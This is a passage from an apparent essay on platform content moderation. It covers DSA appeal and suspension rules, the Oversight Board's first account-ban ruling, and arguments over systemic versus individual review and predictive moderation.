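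Under Article 20, Ana can then complain to the network free of charge for at least six months after it informs her of the decision. If her complaint shows that the post broke no rule, or that her conduct didn't justify the penalty, the network must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the network can't make that decision solely by automated means.

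This protects Ana less than it seems to. A supervisor who approves software's recommendations in bulk might claim to satisfy the article's wording, and even a person who reads each complaint may defer to the original flag. The article sets no fixed deadline and doesn't lift a penalty while a complaint is pending, so her week-long suspension may end before anyone replies. It also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision. According to SMEX, the Oversight Board recommended that safeguard to Meta in October 2025.

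If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets Ana take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body. Husovec describes the routes as independent, so she can also go there without complaining to the network first. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body's decision doesn't bind the network. Ana can still sue, although the DSA leaves the details to national law. Decisions at Appeals Centre Europe take 65 days on average, so a seven-day suspension would probably end before she got one.

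Article 23, which Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* reproduces, requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a prior warning. It doesn't expressly entitle Ana to a warning, because her posts were legal and the network suspended her under its own rules. Users who repeatedly post illegal content therefore have a clearer right to a warning than she does. The network still owes her a statement of reasons and a complaint procedure for the suspension, and it must act proportionately.

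Article 23 also requires platforms, again after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones. Someone whose favourite expression keeps triggering the same false positive has good reason to complain often, but could look like an abuser of the complaint system if the reviewers keep repeating the model's mistake.

Any service that stores users' posts must give reasons, but the complaint, dispute and suspension rules don't apply to micro and small firms or to services that don't count as online platforms. The definition of an online platform excludes a feature that is minor and purely ancillary to another service. A local newspaper's comment section may qualify for that exclusion, in which case the reader who called a planner an idiot could get an explanation but no statutory appeal.

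Meta banned Camille Hanson's English-teaching business in March 2026. She works from Portugal, so these rules should protect her. She says Meta never identified the offending post. If so, its notice seems to fall short of the duty to state the facts behind a decision as specifically as is reasonably possible. Meta also told her she could not request another review, which was at best incomplete, because she could still go to an out-of-court body or a judge.

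Regulators have started to act on such failures. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process breached the DSA, because Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users submit explanations or evidence. A preliminary finding carries no penalty, and Meta can contest it. The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, advertising archive and treatment of researchers. That fine did not help users who had received wrongful strikes. The duty of platforms to engage in good faith with out-of-court dispute bodies also looks weak in practice, since platforms supplied no content in most of the cases Appeals Centre Europe decided.

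### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a ban

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals about individual posts. Users who lose their accounts can't appeal to it, and until 2026 it had never ruled on a permanent ban. Its first such ruling, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), was published on 4 June in a case that Meta itself referred. It concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta had disabled the year before.

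Meta submitted five of the account's posts to the Board. Two showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist, and a third called her a "whore". The fourth used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The fifth showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport. The poster claimed that the couple belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation. The Board agreed that all five posts broke Meta's rules and that the two threats justified a permanent ban.

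Meta can impose such a ban for a single post if the violation is serious enough, or through its strike system, in which each strike expires after a year. This account was close to the strike limit but hadn't reached it, so Meta used the first option. The Board found that Meta had no clear framework for deciding which threats are serious enough, and worried that different reviewers could reach different results from the same facts.

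The Board treated the user's many strikes as evidence that warnings didn't work on him. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. But on Instagram these restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live, which requires more than 1,000 followers. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, as it does on Facebook.

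The man could therefore keep posting throughout every restriction, so his conduct is weak evidence of how he would have responded to a real suspension. The Board doubted that the penalty was effective and suggested making an account read-only for a set period. Instagram has almost no proportionate penalty between losing live broadcasts and losing the account. This gap matters for users with less serious violations, but it doesn't undermine the ban in this case, which was based on threats to someone's life.

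The journalist was also owed a timely process. Meta didn't review either threat promptly, and acted only after she had complained to employees she knew. Meta removed the post with the sexual insult after their first escalation, but found the threats only after the second. The Board concluded that the delay had exposed her to "intolerable risk", and that someone without her contacts would have had no recourse. SMEX considers this a form of discrimination.

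Her case shows that victims of false negatives need procedures too. The DSA partly provides for this by entitling people who report illegal content to a timely decision and, on larger platforms, letting them complain if the platform leaves the content up. But someone reporting a threat needs help more urgently than someone contesting a deletion, and the right to complain about a missed threat is of little use if nobody reads the complaint for a week. According to the Board, faster action in her case might also have given the account holder more opportunities to understand what he had done wrong and correct his behaviour.

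The Board received more than 750 eligible comments, mostly from people who said Meta had disabled their accounts wrongly or without an explanation they could understand. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Some reported that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. Others said they had opened new accounts to pay for Meta's support service and still got no useful help.

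In a comment the Oversight Board published, Levi Beers says he believes he lost his Facebook account because of a group he had run that had been inactive since about 2018. He says Meta gave him no case number, so he couldn't refer to the decision when he asked others to examine it. These comments come from people with a grievance, and the Board didn't investigate each one, so they can't show how often Meta's bans are wrong. But so many describe similar experiences that the confusion probably isn't limited to a few users.

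The Board upheld the man's ban without receiving a statement from him, although it heard from the journalist. Meta had referred the case, so the Board had no appeal from him to consider.

As the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. It set out five principles for Meta and other companies:

1. Publish clear rules on bans, including the thresholds for each penalty.
2. Give banned users detailed reasons, and disclose any role that automation or a government request played.
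3. Share information between platforms about accounts that make credible threats of serious violence.
4. Provide fair appeals, in which users can explain themselves in writing.
5. Report how many accounts the company disables and under which rules.

The Board objects to running an appeal through the same automated process twice and expecting a different result. It asks for human review to be prioritised in "edge cases". York and McSherry, who write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, go further and want people to decide every appeal. The Board's approach requires less human review, but it relies on software to identify the difficult cases, and a model that classifies a news report as abuse with high confidence won't mark it as an edge case.

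The principle on sharing information needs more safeguards than the Board describes. It would help people like the journalist, whose abuser also posted on other companies' platforms. But if Meta wrongly lists someone as a violent threat, that person could lose several accounts at once. The Board doesn't say how people would learn that they were on such a list or get removed from it.

### Correcting the system or hearing the person

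Douek is sceptical of the whole approach of adding notices and appeals. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on about 1.1 million posts and comments a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. An error rate of just 1% would mean 11,000 mistakes a day. Douek argues that no system can get every decision right, so a platform should choose which errors it prefers, measure them and answer for the result.

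Appeals also come only after the company has written the rule, trained the model and chosen the threshold. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) gives the example of a platform that removed a picture of Captain America punching a Nazi because it showed a Nazi. An appeal can restore the picture, but only a change to the system will prevent similar removals.

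Klonick writes that Douek's proposed alternative includes yearly moderation plans, compliance reports and audits, with a government agency to enforce them. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes the underlying idea as learning from administrative law instead of from the courts.

Klonick accepts much of the diagnosis, including that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. But individual decisions are part of the system, and Klonick fears that treating them as a distraction will endanger protections that advocates spent years winning. Audits can also become a performance, and Klonick cites research by Ethan Bernstein showing that closer observation can lead people to hide what they do. The sharpest objection is to the agency, because a government that could enforce an undefined standard of "quality" in moderation would have power over its citizens' speech.

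A simpler objection, which Beers made to the Board, is that a permanent ban is not a "small error" for the person banned. Suppose a platform bans 5,000 accounts a day and 50 of the bans are mistakes. An auditor who rechecks a random 400 will find about four of them, enough to estimate the error rate roughly and recommend a higher threshold. The other 46 or so people stay banned, because the new threshold applies only to later decisions.

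Individual appeals can fail to reveal that a platform wrongly hides one group's posts more often than another's. Suppose a platform wrongly hides 5% of acceptable posts in one dialect and 1% in another. Reviewers could decide every appeal correctly without noticing the difference, because each of them sees one post at a time. Measuring the gap requires sampling posts from both dialects, whether or not their authors complained.

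The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Douek wants "robust procedural protections" for people who lose their accounts, and lesser ones for mild measures such as attaching a link to further information. Husovec agrees, to a limited extent, that users should have stronger rights when the action is more severe. Douek also says the discussion must start by accepting that errors are inevitable, but warns that companies could use this to excuse negligence.

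Staffing needs support the same division. If a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing all 5,000 bans would require about 104 people working eight-hour days, while reviewing a million prompts and hidden posts with the same care would require nearly 21,000. The table shows one way a platform could divide the work.

| Action | For each person | Across all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or place in a review queue | Freedom to ignore the prompt; no penalty without a separate decision | Random checks for mistakes, by language and dialect |
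| Hiding or deletion | Notice, the rule and a simple appeal | Random checks, including posts whose authors never complained |
| Strike or short suspension | The post at issue, and an answer before the penalty ends | Regular audits of strikes, including uncontested ones |
| Permanent ban | Human review before the ban, except in emergencies; a written answer; access to personal data | Published numbers of bans and reversals under each rule |

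The second row is the hardest. Platforms hide and delete far too many posts to review each one carefully, yet a wrong deletion can lead to a strike, and enough strikes lead to a ban. A quick appeal may be adequate for a single post if the platform re-examines every earlier strike before it closes the account. Otherwise, a user can be banned because of a series of small decisions that nobody examined closely.

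Platforms also have to use what they learn from each of the two kinds of oversight in the other. When a user wins an appeal, the platform should look for other people who lost posts for the same reason. Without that link, people can remain penalized after reviewers clear them, as happened in 2026 when a software fault at Discord kept cleared users banned.

### Acting before an offence

Everything so far concerns posts that already exist. Predicting which conversations will turn hostile or which users will offend raises the more basic objection that nobody has done anything wrong yet.

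Lawyers have long been especially suspicious of prior restraint, the practice of preventing speech instead of punishing it afterwards. A speaker who is punished can still defend the words, and the public can judge whether the punishment was fair. When a filter stops a post from appearing, readers never learn that it existed. Douek notes that most algorithmic moderation happens at upload and so acts as a prior restraint. In American law the doctrine applies to governments, but the reasons behind it also apply to a private filter that few people can see.

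Users penalized for what they are predicted to write can't defend themselves by explaining their words, as they could if an upload filter had blocked something they wrote. Instead, they would have to prove that they weren't going to offend. They may also change their minds, as people often do during a quarrel, and a penalty takes away the chance to show it.

Forecasts about people also raise the problem of profiling. A model may rely on the age of an account, the groups a person belongs to or the people they follow, and so classify someone as dangerous because of what others with similar characteristics have done. Klonick quotes the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba's warning that automated moderation creates new information for surveillance and raises concerns about racial profiling. The DSA offers only limited protection. Husovec explains that, according to Recital 56, it provides no legal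 basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. The recital doesn't prohibit profiling to identify breaches of a platform's own rules, though other laws, such as data protection law, may restrict it.

The law accepts some action before harm occurs. Under Article 18 of the DSA, a platform that learns of information suggesting a likely crime against someone's life or safety must inform the authorities. The ban that the Oversight Board upheld was also partly a judgment about future danger. But in both cases the platform acts on specific evidence, such as a bullseye over a journalist's face, rather than on a statistical resemblance to past offenders.

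Defenders of forecasting can reply that a prompt or a review punishes no one, which is convincing for the mildest uses. If a site tells people that a discussion seems tense and lets them post anyway, a false alarm delays them by a few seconds and perhaps irritates them. The argument is less convincing if the prompts are so frequent that people start avoiding harmless words, but the site can reduce that harm by showing fewer prompts.

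Sending a conversation to a moderator seems equally harmless, since the moderator can look at it and do nothing. But watching particular users more closely can decide who gets punished, even though a review isn't itself a punishment. Suppose two users each break a minor rule four times a year. The platform reviews half the posts of the user its model rates as risky and 5% of the other's, and catches every violation it reviews. The first user will get two strikes a year on average, and the second will get one every five years. The platform's records will then seem to confirm the model's prediction, even though both users behaved the same way.

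The reply fails when a platform holds back or hides what someone writes, because the person loses something they would otherwise have had and has no choice in the matter. A platform can still reasonably hold a post because of its text, if it tells the author and a reviewer reads the post soon. It is much harder to justify holding a post because its author seems likely to offend, since a reviewer may find nothing wrong with the text and the model will still flag the author's next post.

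Predicted toxicity can't justify suspending a user. A forecast that is wrong about most of the people it selects is too inaccurate, and a more accurate one would still punish people for something they haven't done. The suspended person would also have fewer rights than an ordinary offender. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give reasons when it acts because a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms. If a platform suspended Ana because a model predicted that she would post abuse next month, it would have no such content to cite and could argue that it owed her no statement of reasons.
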